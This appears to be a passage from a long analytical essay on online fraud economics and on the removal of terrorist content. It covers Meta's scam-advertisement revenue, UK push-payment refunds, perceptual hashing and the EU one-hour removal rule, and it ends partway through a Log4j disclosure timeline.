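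In the conversation that followed, a former army officer who had worked with the recruiter believed he was talking to her. The messaging company can restrict an account whose user suddenly starts acting like a salesman. It earns little from the fraud, but restrictions annoy honest users, and it cannot read the fraudster's messages on an encrypted service.

The officer then paid C$40,000. A bank can delay a payment like this or call the customer, but customers resent that when the payment is genuine. If the law doesn't require a refund, the bank loses nothing by allowing the payment. The bank may also see little that looks suspicious. UK Finance notes that investment scams often begin with small payments, and that victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average.

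Finally, the thief had to move the money out of reach. Criminals commonly use money mules (people who lend or sell their bank accounts) or convert the money into cryptocurrency. The receiving bank could close a mule's account, and a cryptocurrency exchange could freeze a deposit, but checks cost money and an exchange earns a fee on each trade. In this case, police traced C$65,000 from several victims to Nigerian bank accounts, which a Canadian investigator said the police could not touch.

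British banks use such stories to argue that other firms should share the cost. According to UK Finance, two-thirds of the cases in which customers send money to a fraudster begin online, and another 17 per cent begin by telephone or text. The online cases account for only 32 per cent of the money lost, because many are small purchase scams. The figures rely on victims' reports of where the scam began, and for about a quarter of the losses nobody could establish the origin.

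### What Meta earned from scam advertisements

Paid advertisements give a platform a more direct interest in fraud. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. That total included advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so it is not an estimate of scam revenue alone. Meta also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, a narrower category limited to those with clear signs of fraud. These brought in about $7 billion a year, which works out at roughly an eighth of a cent per view. Neither revenue figure measures victims' losses.

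Meta's automated systems banned an advertiser only if they estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. If they accurately estimated a 90 per cent chance for each of 100 advertisers, Meta would accept all 100, about 90 of them fraudsters, to avoid banning about 10 honest businesses. Meta charged such suspects more in its advertising auctions so that fewer of their advertisements would win. The higher prices also recovered some of the revenue Meta lost.

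Managers weighed the cost of stricter enforcement against likely penalties. They expected fines of up to $1 billion but estimated that the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk earned $3.5 billion every six months. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers had instructions not to take actions costing more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, or about $135 million.

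Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 per cent projection "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15 per cent was not a hard limit. He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams, but users also stop reporting when their reports lead to no action.

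The documents contain better evidence about enforcement, which shows that Meta could quickly reduce banned advertising when it tried. In 2024 Meta calculated that 19 per cent of its revenue from Chinese advertisers, who sell to users abroad, came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

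Taiwan used the law to force a similar effort. After an earlier rule for financial advertisers disappointed its regulators, it required large platforms to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff understood that each unverified scam advertisement could bring a $180,000 fine and calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, so Meta complied. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29 per cent in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reports a 96 per cent fall in investment scam advertisements, but it credits a wider programme that includes its own AI scanner and a reporting portal.

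When an advertiser could not reach users in Taiwan, Meta's software showed the same advertisements more often to people in other countries. Staff concluded that Meta would have to verify advertisers worldwide to prevent this. They estimated the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where legislators insisted. Stone replied that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that verified advertisers already supplied 70 per cent of revenue.

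Official action by the end of 2025 was modest compared with these sums. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 that year for four violations. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued the company in December, and Meta disputes the claims. Two US senators asked the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and the European Commission formally requested information.

### Making intermediaries pay

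Meta's staff calculated that if European and British law made the company liable for its users' scam losses, the cost could reach $9.3 billion. That would be more than it earned from its riskiest advertisements. Britain made banks and other payment firms liable instead.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The rule followed a formal complaint by the consumer group Which? in 2016 (Which?, 2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) caps refunds at £85,000, with an excess of £100. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for money mules among its own customers. The rule does not cover larger businesses or transfers abroad.

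Victims now get more of their money back. UK Finance says that in the rule's first year, firms refunded 88 per cent of the losses it covers. Across all APP fraud, including cases outside the rule, the share of money returned rose from 42 per cent in 2020 to 61 per cent in 2025. But total APP losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576 million, and the number of cases rose by 7 per cent.

Those totals combine two kinds of scam, and losses from them have moved in opposite directions. In the first kind, the victim means to pay a real solicitor, supplier or bank, and the criminal substitutes his own account. The share of APP losses from these scams has fallen from more than half in 2020 to just under a quarter. Banks can counter them effectively by checking whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed. In the second kind, the victim means to pay the criminal, believing him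 to be a seller, a lover or an investment adviser. Losses from these scams rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million. Name checks do not stop them, and many victims ignore warnings.

It is too early to conclude that refunds fail to reduce fraud. Victims may take years to recognise an investment scam, so some cases in the 2025 figures began before the rule took effect. Still, the increase is disappointing for the rule's supporters. UK Finance uses it to argue that technology and telecoms firms should pay too. The banks have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they are right that a platform can still profit from an advertisement that costs a bank £85,000.

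Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, includes telecoms firms but covers much less fraud. It applies when a victim enters his banking details on a fake website and a criminal uses them to take money. If the bank failed in a specified duty, such as sending an alert, the bank pays. If the bank did its duty but the telecoms firm did not, the telecoms firm pays. If both did theirs, the victim bears the loss. Police figures show total scam losses falling by about 13 per cent in the first half of 2025, but most of those losses came from scams outside the framework, so it can't explain much of the fall.

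Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, is broader. It lets the government impose duties on banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms, with fines of around A$50 million for serious failures. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that broke its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund. Reported losses had already fallen from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about A$2 billion in 2024, so the law cannot have caused that fall. Likelier causes include a national centre, opened in 2023, through which firms and the government share scam reports.

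The three systems would treat the same victim differently. Suppose someone sees an advertisement on Facebook and transfers 10,000 in local currency to a fake investment firm in the same country. In Britain, his bank and the firm's bank would normally refund him. In Singapore, he would get nothing under the framework, because he made the payment himself. In Australia, once the duties apply, he would have to show that his bank or Facebook had breached one.

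### Why card fraud turned out differently

For decades, card issuers have borne much of the loss from stolen cards. American law has limited a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 since the 1970s, and British banks refund almost every victim. Issuers therefore save money whenever they prevent a fraud.

British card fraud cost £618 million in 2016 and £595 million in 2025. Losses per £100 spent on cards fell from 8.4p to 5.7p. The number of successful frauds (N × p in the formula introduced earlier) more than doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, but the average loss (L) fell by more than half, from about £340 to £158, so the total hardly changed.

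Issuers achieved this partly through technology. Chips made cards hard to copy, and losses from counterfeit cards fell from £37 million to under £5 million. Criminals moved to remote purchases with stolen card numbers, which now make up 71 per cent of the losses. Banks answered with one-time passcodes, and criminals now talk customers into revealing the codes. Even so, issuers and banks have kept losses from rising.

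Liability may not be the whole explanation. A bank can decline a suspicious card payment without having to persuade a customer who believes it is genuine, and card networks can reverse a payment after a dispute, while money sent by bank transfer is usually gone within seconds. But the comparison with APP fraud is unusually close, because it involves the same banks, customers and years. Between 2020 and 2025, losses from payments that customers had not authorised fell by 10 per cent, while losses from payments they had been tricked into authorising rose by 37 per cent.

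American data show a similar division. In 2025, credit cards were the most common payment method in fraud reports to the FTC, but bank payments accounted for the largest losses, followed by cryptocurrency.

### Scam compounds and borders

Much of this fraud is an organised industry. Gangs in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos run compounds where workers, many of them trafficked and held by force, follow scripts to carry out romance and investment scams. In its April 2025 report *Inflection Point*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated the annual profits of the region's scam centres at just under $40 billion. Reuters found that Meta's staff had cited an estimate of $63 billion for the yearly damage to consumers worldwide. The first figure measures criminals' profits and the second measures victims' losses, and both are rough because the businesses are secret.

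Governments have tried to cut off the compounds' supplies. In February 2025 Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet service to several border areas of Myanmar, and armed groups there released about 7,000 workers. Some compounds turned to generators and Starlink satellite terminals. In October SpaceX, which owns Starlink, said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. The UN office had already warned that the gangs were spreading to Africa, the Pacific and elsewhere, partly in response to pressure in Southeast Asia.

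In the largest action, in October 2025, American prosecutors announced the seizure of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion, and charged Chen Zhi, chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with directing forced-labour scam compounds. The company denied wrongdoing. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. Police can thus seize enormous sums, but an American indictment does not bring a suspect to an American court if other governments send him elsewhere.

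Smaller cases follow the same pattern. Prosecutors in Illinois said that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had led victims into WhatsApp groups, where people operating from China posed as American investment advisers and sold them overpriced shares. The FBI seized $214 million. Prosecutors charged seven people from Taiwan and Malaysia and believed that all seven were still at large abroad. Consultants hired by Meta concluded that the Chinese authorities generally do not interfere with fraudulent advertisers whose victims live overseas.

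Enforcement within a country has its own limits. The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and brought 40 fraud cases in its fiscal year, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). That is one case for every 75,000 reports, though a single case can close a business with thousands of victims. Warning people may save more money than prosecution. The FBI contacts people it believes are in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam and estimates that this has prevented more than $500 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

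### What AI has added so far

Criminals can now copy a relative's voice from a short recording or impersonate an executive on a video call. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the supposed finance chief, were deepfakes. Cases like this show that the method works, but not how common it is.

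The FBI's first separate count of complaints that referred to AI found 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million, as PPC Land reports. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of these losses. AI-related complaints made up 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses. Even if all $893 million were new that year, it would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion rise in total losses since 2024.

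The true figure could be higher or lower, because the FBI's method depends on the victim mentioning AI. Someone fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that AI was used, while someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot" may mention AI even though the swindler used none. UK Finance has no separate category for AI-assisted fraud, so its figures don't show how common it is.

Legitimate businesses supply some of the tools that fraudsters use. When Horwitz placed a test advertisement for an investment paying an impossible 10 per cent a week, Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variations, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". He declined them, and his original advertisement reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries, one from a man who was up all night looking for work.

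### Is fraud contained?

The best argument that online fraud has been kept in check begins with how small the losses are relative to spending. Americans spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so the losses reported to the FBI come to about 0.1 per cent of that, and even the Consumer Federation's estimate is under 1 per cent. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without authorisation in 2025, and scams that impersonate banks and the police cost less than in any year since 2020. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that Americans' complaints about unwanted calls were about 48 per cent lower in fiscal 2025 than in 2021. On this view, defenders succeed once they have the right tools and a reason to use them, and investment scams are the next problem to solve.

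The case that online fraud has not been kept in check starts with how fast losses are growing and who bears them. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 26 per cent in 2025, and at that rate would double every three years. Americans over 60 lost $7.7 billion, and retired people who lose their savings cannot earn them back. Criminals have also moved to where defences are weakest. In 2025, people lost more to fraudsters who contacted them through social media than through any other method, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. The biggest social media company had calculated that it would earn more from suspect advertisements than it expected to pay in fines.

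The second case is stronger for fraud as a whole. Unauthorised card fraud in Britain has stayed within limits and has fallen relative to spending. Investment fraud, however, is not falling and has no visible limit. It costs more than any other type of crime in the FBI's figures and more than any other kind of authorised push payment fraud in Britain. People tolerate it only in that they keep using the internet.

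## Has terrorist content been kept in check?

Spammers and fraudsters want money, so banks and card networks can ruin their business. People who post terrorist propaganda mostly want an audience, and only the services that carry the material can deny them one. The large platforms have become good at blocking copies of known material but are worse at recognising anything new, and much of what they block turns up on smaller services. Nobody has measured how much terrorist content is online, so it is unknown whether the total has fallen.

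### How platforms recognise a video they have seen before

Most automatic blocking relies on hashing, which turns a file into a short fingerprint that software can compare with a list. Platforms use perceptual hashing, which records roughly what a picture looks like, because changing a single pixel changes the whole fingerprint produced by an ordinary cryptographic hash. Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed an early system, PhotoDNA, in 2009 to find copies of known child abuse images. PhotoDNA converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each part.

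A simplified example shows why small edits don't matter. Suppose a picture has four squares, with brightnesses of 200 at top left, 60 at top right, 180 at bottom left and 40 at bottom right. The fingerprint has a 1 for each square brighter than the midpoint, 120, and a 0 for each of the others, so it is 1010. Brightening the whole picture by 20 raises the midpoint to 140 and leaves the fingerprint unchanged. But flipping the picture left to right gives 0101, which differs in every position.

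Real fingerprints are longer. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, uses 256 bits, and Facebook's documentation gives a suggested limit of 31 differing bits for two images to count as a match. If the bits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, they would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so a chance match would be at least 12 standard deviations below the average. Saving a picture at lower quality changes only a few bits, but adding a thick border or filming a recording off a screen can change far more than 31. A platform could allow a bigger difference, but it would block more innocent pictures. At any setting, a platform can't match a new video until somebody finds it and adds its fingerprint to the list.

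Platforms gain most from hashing when they pool their lists. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its members share a database of fingerprints without exchanging the videos themselves. When a member finds a match, it decides under its own rules whether to remove the material. The database held fingerprints of 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). A record seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026): Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype.

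That database is small compared with the lists of child abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 514,831 such images and videos in 2025 alone, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps companies deal with terrorist material, attributes the gap to the fact that such material varies a great deal and often depends on context. An image of child abuse is illegal whoever posts it, but an execution video may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a crime on another. Outsiders find it hard to check what companies have put in the shared database. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised changes during 2025 to make the database more transparent and accurate.

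### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. According to Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 in total before the company removed the original. No user reported the video until 29 minutes after it began, 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before Facebook learned of the video, someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

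Facebook then added the video's fingerprint to its blocklist. Over the next 24 hours it found and removed about 1.5 million copies, and its filters stopped 1.2 million of these, or about 80 per cent, before they appeared on the site. Users managed to post the other 300,000, and many had altered the video to get it past the filters. Screen recordings were especially hard to detect, according to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), so the company began matching the soundtrack as well. It shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other GIFCT members. Each version had nearly 2,000 copies on average, so a new fingerprint could have stopped that many uploads, but someone had to find the version first.

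YouTube had the same problem. It told The Washington Post that users were uploading a new copy every second. According to the Post's story, reprinted as NDTV's *A Group Helped Spread New Zealand Massacre Video To Millions*, Facebook had not disclosed how many people saw the 300,000 copies that got through. If only ten people saw each, the audience would have been three million, several hundred times that of the original. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, attributed much of the difficulty to the number of variants, according to Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating*. Facebook eventually removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, yet Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* still found copies on the site a year later.

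The attack led to several reforms. Facebook began temporarily barring people from live streaming if they broke its most serious rules. In May 2019 the leaders of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to stop terrorist material spreading. GIFCT became an independent organisation with its own staff and set up an emergency procedure through which members alert one another to an attack and share digital fingerprints of the footage. It used the procedure seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025. The increase may reflect more attacks, but it may also reflect changes GIFCT made to the procedure in 2025.

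A shooting in Buffalo, New York, tested the new arrangements in May 2022. The gunman killed ten people at a supermarket and streamed the attack on Twitch. Twitch said it cut off the stream within two minutes of the first shots, much faster than Facebook had acted three years earlier. But a viewer had recorded the stream, and a copy on a smaller site, Streamable, drew more than three million views before the site removed it.

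### The one-hour rule

The European Union decided that voluntary cooperation was not enough. Since June 2022 an authority in any member state has been able to order a hosting service to remove terrorist content, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour. The rule applies to any service that publishes users' material in the EU, wherever the company is based, but not to private messages. It defines terrorist content broadly, as material that incites terrorist offences, threatens them, explains how to commit them or recruits for a terrorist group. Glorifying an attack can count as incitement, but journalism, art and research are exempt. American law requires much less of platforms. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) the Supreme Court refused to hold them liable for an Islamic State attack merely because the group had used their services.

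Authorities can also send a referral, which asks a company to check the material against its own rules and does not oblige it to do anything. Europol, the EU's police agency, runs the system that carries both. It supplied the following figures for a Dutch government evaluation, *Evaluatie Uitvoeringswet verordening terroristische online inhoud*, which appeared in July 2026:

| Period | Removal orders | Referrals |
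|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 329 | 6,623 |
| 2024 | 1,022 | 22,346 |
| 2025 | 681 | 45,734 |
| January to June 2026 | 372 | 47,841 |

The first row is the least certain. Its figure for orders fits the European Commission's total of around 350 up to the end of 2023, cited in *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online* (Pingen, 2024). But the Commission counted 14,615 referrals over the same period, more than twice Europol's later figure.

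Orders fell by a third in 2025 while referrals doubled, and in the first half of 2026 authorities sent almost 130 referrals for every order. German police issued 245 orders in 2025, down from 482, because companies were removing more material at the referral stage, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026). A referral is only a request, but a company has good reason to act on it if it knows an order may follow.

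Companies obey nearly all the orders they receive. Heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* reports that German and foreign providers together failed to carry out 0.8 per cent of Germany's orders in 2025, or about two orders. The police said that even Telegram complied. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists 15 orders and no failures. In the Netherlands, which accounted for about a fifth of the EU's orders in 2024 and 2025, companies met the deadline in almost every case and the authority imposed no fines.

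In the Netherlands, the delay comes before the removal order is issued. Officials search for material by hand and only during office hours. When they find some, they give the police 48 hours to object, in case removing it would harm an investigation. A video could therefore stay up for two days after officials find it, before the company is ordered to remove it within an hour. One platform told the evaluators that it kept staff on call across several time zones to meet the one-hour deadline, though it had received only a handful of orders, nearly all during office hours.

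Some governments have barely used the law. Irish police issued their first removal order in 2025 and no others that year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. Ireland's record matters because Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube all have their European base or legal representative there, though authorities elsewhere can send them orders too. In January 2023, the Commission started proceedings against 22 member states for failing to appoint authorities or meet related duties. It later took Bulgaria, Ireland and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice, as BTA's *European Commission Refers Bulgaria to Court of Justice for Failing to Comply* reports.

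The European Commission (2024) concluded, using information from governments, Europol and the companies, that the law had helped to limit the spread of terrorist content. *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), published by WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, was more cautious. It found that individual orders plainly work, but it could not determine whether the total amount of terrorist content had fallen, because nobody had measured it before the law took effect. The Commission said in February 2026 that it would complete its own evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation*.

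### Where propagandists go next

Suspending accounts may limit a terrorist group's reach on social media, even if its supporters can open new ones. *Disrupting Daesh* (2019), by Maura Conway and colleagues, followed 722 Twitter accounts that supported Islamic State and 451 that supported other jihadist groups in early 2017. Twitter was pursuing Islamic State much harder. It suspended about 65 per cent of the pro-Islamic State accounts within 70 days of their creation, but fewer than 20 per cent of the others. The accounts supporting other groups posted six times as many tweets and gained 13 times as many followers.

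This comparison is useful because both sets of accounts used Twitter at the same time. It isn't a proper experiment, since Twitter did not suspend accounts at random and the groups may have had different habits. For example, an Islamic State supporter who expects to lose an account within days has little reason to put effort into it. Still, a thirteenfold difference in followers is hard to explain without the suspensions, because people who returned under new names couldn't bring their followers with them.

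Many of them had already moved to Telegram, a messaging service with public channels and private chats. Europol organised two campaigns against jihadist propaganda there, in October 2018 and November 2019. Amarnath Amarasingam, Shiraz Maher and Charlie Winter compared the campaigns in *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (2021), using records of what Islamic State's supporters posted and which other services they linked to. The first campaign made little difference. In the second, Telegram deleted channels and accounts on a large scale and kept deleting their replacements, which badly damaged the network. Supporters tried smaller services such as TamTam and Hoop Messenger but failed to rebuild the network there.

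Spammers recovered from the loss of McColo because they could switch to another, similar hosting company. Propagandists have fewer alternatives because they need a service that ordinary people already use. But the people who follow a group to an obscure or encrypted service are likely to be its most committed supporters, and the police may find them harder to watch there.

### How many people see it

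A platform may remove twice as many terrorist videos because users posted twice as many or because its software improved, so removal counts do not show whether such content has been kept in check. Prevalence, the share of all views that are of terrorist content, is a better measure. Meta has estimated it by checking samples of what people see on Facebook, and has reported that it is no more than about 0.05 per cent. If two billion people each saw 100 posts a day, that limit would allow 100 million views of terrorist content a day. The true number could be far lower, because Meta finds too few cases in its samples to give more than an upper limit.

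Outsiders cannot verify the estimate, and small services publish nothing comparable. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 62 officials, company staff and other experts for a report it published in January 2026. The agency found that companies use different definitions of terrorist content and seldom give separate figures by region or language. Several companies with relevant experience refused to take part.

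### What the system misses

Much of the remaining material is on services with few or no moderators. The Dutch evaluation describes "homeless" providers, which have no office or legal representative in the EU, so authorities have nowhere to send an order and may be unable to collect a fine. The law does not cover encrypted groups on WhatsApp and Telegram. High compliance rates therefore come largely from companies that were willing to cooperate. FRA found that authorities send their orders to a limited number of providers, not necessarily the ones where terrorist content is most common.

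Under the EU law, if a company has received two final orders within a year, an authority can declare it "exposed" to terrorist content and require it to take preventive measures. No authority had done so by the end of 2023, according to the European Commission. The Dutch authority still had not by mid-2026.

What officials and companies find also depends on what they look for. FRA reports that the vast majority of removal orders concern jihadist material, although experts increasingly worry about the far right. In the Netherlands, however, 159 of 187 orders in 2025 concerned right-wing material. The Dutch authority warned against reading much into this, since such material may have been easier to find on the platforms it searched.

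Moderation is weaker in some languages than in others. Internal Facebook documents that became public in 2021 showed that the company's software for detecting terrorism wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. Poor language skills cause wrongful deletions, and they also cause moderators to miss real incitement in dialects they can't follow.

Some companies have since cut the staff who do this work. X told Australia's online safety regulator that its trust and safety staff had fallen by 30 per cent worldwide in the months after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Meta reduced its automatic enforcement against minor offences in January 2025 but kept it for terrorism. Staff cuts probably do the most damage to decisions about new or ambiguous videos, since known ones are blocked automatically.

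Generative AI makes that judgement more important. Dutch officials regularly find old footage and manifestos that people have recycled with AI or other tools, or disguised with blurring and added logos. In 2019, producing 800 versions of the Christchurch video took a crowd of volunteers. One person with editing software can now produce that many, and each version that falls outside the matching limit needs a new fingerprint. AI can also generate new propaganda, against which hashing offers no protection.

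### What the system removes by mistake

To find new material, platforms use classifiers, which estimate how closely an upload resembles earlier terrorist content. When such content is rare, most of what even an accurate classifier flags can be lawful. Suppose users upload ten million videos, of which 1,000 are terrorist propaganda, and the classifier judges 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 990 propaganda videos and 99,990 lawful ones, so only about one flagged video in 100 will be propaganda. Human reviewers could correct these mistakes, but FRA found that they often lack the time, working conditions or language skills to do so.

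Some of these mistakes destroy evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on videos of executions from social media. The same year, YouTube's new detection software removed thousands of videos that Syrians had posted to document the war. Human Rights Watch later checked 5,396 pieces of social media content it had cited as evidence of abuses, and reported in *Video Unavailable* (2020) that 619 of them, or 11 per cent, had disappeared. It could not always tell whether a platform or the user had removed them. A prosecutor may still obtain a deleted video if the company has kept a copy, but must first know that the video existed.

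The figures on appeals are incomplete but not reassuring. X received 4,351 requests to restore removed content under the EU law in 2025 and granted 450, about one in ten. It received only 15 removal orders that year, so nearly all these requests must have concerned its own decisions. German hosting services removed 16,771 items in 2024, received 141 complaints and restored the content in 20 cases, according to heise online's *Combating terrorism*. In 2025 the German police received objections to six of their orders, and all six succeeded.

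Six orders out of 245 is a small share, and people may object only when they have a strong case. The Dutch evaluators found no sign that officials were systematically removing lawful material, although no one had challenged an order there and no court had reviewed one. But a lack of challenges is weak evidence that the orders were accurate. FRA notes that users may never learn why their post disappeared, may have to sue in another country, and may find that the post has lost its relevance by the time they win. It concludes that Muslims and Arabic speakers face the greatest risk of wrongful removal. The people it interviewed feared that some would stop posting lawful opinions to avoid attracting the security services' attention.

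### Less content, less violence?

Governments remove terrorist content mainly to prevent attacks, and there is some reason to think such content can contribute to them. The Buffalo gunman wrote that he came across a short clip of the Christchurch shooting on the message board 4chan, and that it led him to the full video and the shooter's manifesto. A killer's account of his own motives is not reliable, but he copied the Christchurch attack closely. His case also shows that prevalence may be a poor measure of danger. A filter that cuts the audience from a million people to a thousand would be very effective against spam, but with terrorist content the next attacker may be among the remaining thousand.

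Statistical evidence is scarce. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021) that attacks on refugees in Germany rose with anti-refugee sentiment online, particularly in places where more people used Facebook. The connection weakened during local internet and Facebook outages. Because these outages were unrelated to local politics, this is good evidence that what people read online can affect violence. But the study looked at hostility to refugees in general, much of which was lawful and which a rule against terrorist content would not cover.

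The decline of Islamic State is even harder to interpret. Its attacks in Europe became less frequent after 2017, when Twitter was suspending its supporters within weeks. In the same period the group lost Mosul and Raqqa, and with them most of its territory, income and media staff. European police were also arresting more of its recruits. Any of these could have reduced both the propaganda and the attacks.

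Better data might not show whether removing content prevents attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose a country suffers an average of ten a year and removal prevents two of them. Random variation alone would often take the yearly total to seven or thirteen. Even if nothing else changed, researchers would need about 17 years of figures from before the policy and 17 from after it to have an even chance of detecting the difference. So removal could be saving lives every year without anyone being able to prove it, and a defender of internet government cannot cite the number of attacks as proof that it works.

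## Do the internet's technical and security bodies have a better record?

The internet's technical and security bodies have a better record than those that fight fraud, at least at keeping systems compatible. Admirers of internet government often have these engineers in mind rather than content moderators. A web address leads to the same site in Lagos and Lima, and competing companies usually work together to fix serious flaws in widely used software, though no treaty requires either. The technical and security bodies have had much less success at getting firms to prevent harm to other people.

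### Names, numbers and protocols

Anyone can join the mailing lists on which the IETF's engineers develop protocols. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by counting votes. They have rough consensus when most participants agree and someone has answered the serious objections. The IETF cannot make anyone adopt the protocols it publishes.

Five regional internet registries, one for each large part of the world, give out numerical addresses. They are non-profit bodies whose members are mostly network operators. Each registry records who holds which block of addresses. It can cancel an entry or refuse to issue a block, but the owners of the routers that carry traffic decide which routes to accept.

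ICANN coordinates the root zone, the master list computers use to find the directory for each top-level domain, such as .com. It signs contracts with domain registries, the companies that keep the database for each generic top-level domain, and it accredits the registrars that sell names to the public. ICANN can punish these firms. For example, a registrar that loses its accreditation can no longer sell .com names. ICANN has no such power over a hosting company or a bank, and little over country domains such as .de.

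Most firms follow the standards without any threat, because leaving would hurt them. Suppose a network operator with 10 million customers could save £5 a year per customer by using its own addressing scheme, and each customer would pay £300 a year to reach the rest of the internet. The operator would save £50 million a year but cut its customers off from a service worth £3 billion a year to them. As long as everyone else follows the standard, the operator does better to follow it too. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone.

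The same logic can hold back improvements. In the 1990s the IETF specified a new addressing system, IPv6, because the old addresses were running out. Nearly 30 years later only about half of Google's users connect through it, since an operator gains little by moving before the others. In 2000 the IETF also recommended that operators discard outgoing traffic with forged source addresses, which attackers use to flood their victims. Filtering costs the operator money and mainly protects other networks, and many operators still don't do it. The IETF's standing among engineers wasn't enough to secure compliance in either case.

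### How security response grew

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers by exploiting weak passwords and flaws in mail software. He meant it to spread quietly, but it repeatedly infected the same machines until they stopped working. A common estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Engineers at several universities analyzed the worm within days, but some sites had disconnected for safety and could not receive the removal instructions.

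The US Defense Department's research agency responded by paying for the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to take reports and pass on warnings. Other organisations set up their own teams. When another worm struck NASA's network in 1989, teams in different countries had trouble coordinating, and in 1990 they formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It now has more than 700 member teams. FIRST helps its members learn, before an emergency, whom to call and whom to trust, but it cannot give them orders.

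Security researchers and software companies also disagreed about whether to publish security flaws. Some researchers published every flaw immediately to shame the company into fixing it, while companies preferred that nobody publish anything. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the company prepares a fix, and both publish after an agreed time. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90. If the company does nothing, the finder can publish anyway, and most companies act because they fear this.

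The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue dates from 1999. Until then, two security products might use different names for the same flaw, so a customer could not tell whether they were warning about one problem or two. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, began giving each flaw a single number. Hundreds of companies and agencies now assign the numbers under shared rules.

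### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Log4j is a free piece of software that records events inside other programs, and a few volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintained it. In 2021 it had a flaw that let an attacker take over a server just by getting it to record a certain kind of text, for example by typing the text into a login box. Log4j would read an address in the text, fetch code from there and run it. The repair went as follows:

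1. On 24 November Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw privately to Apache.
2. Apache reserved a CVE number two days later, and the volunteers began writing a fix.
3. On 9 December, before the fix was ready for release, somebody published working attack code. Apache issued the new version within about a day.
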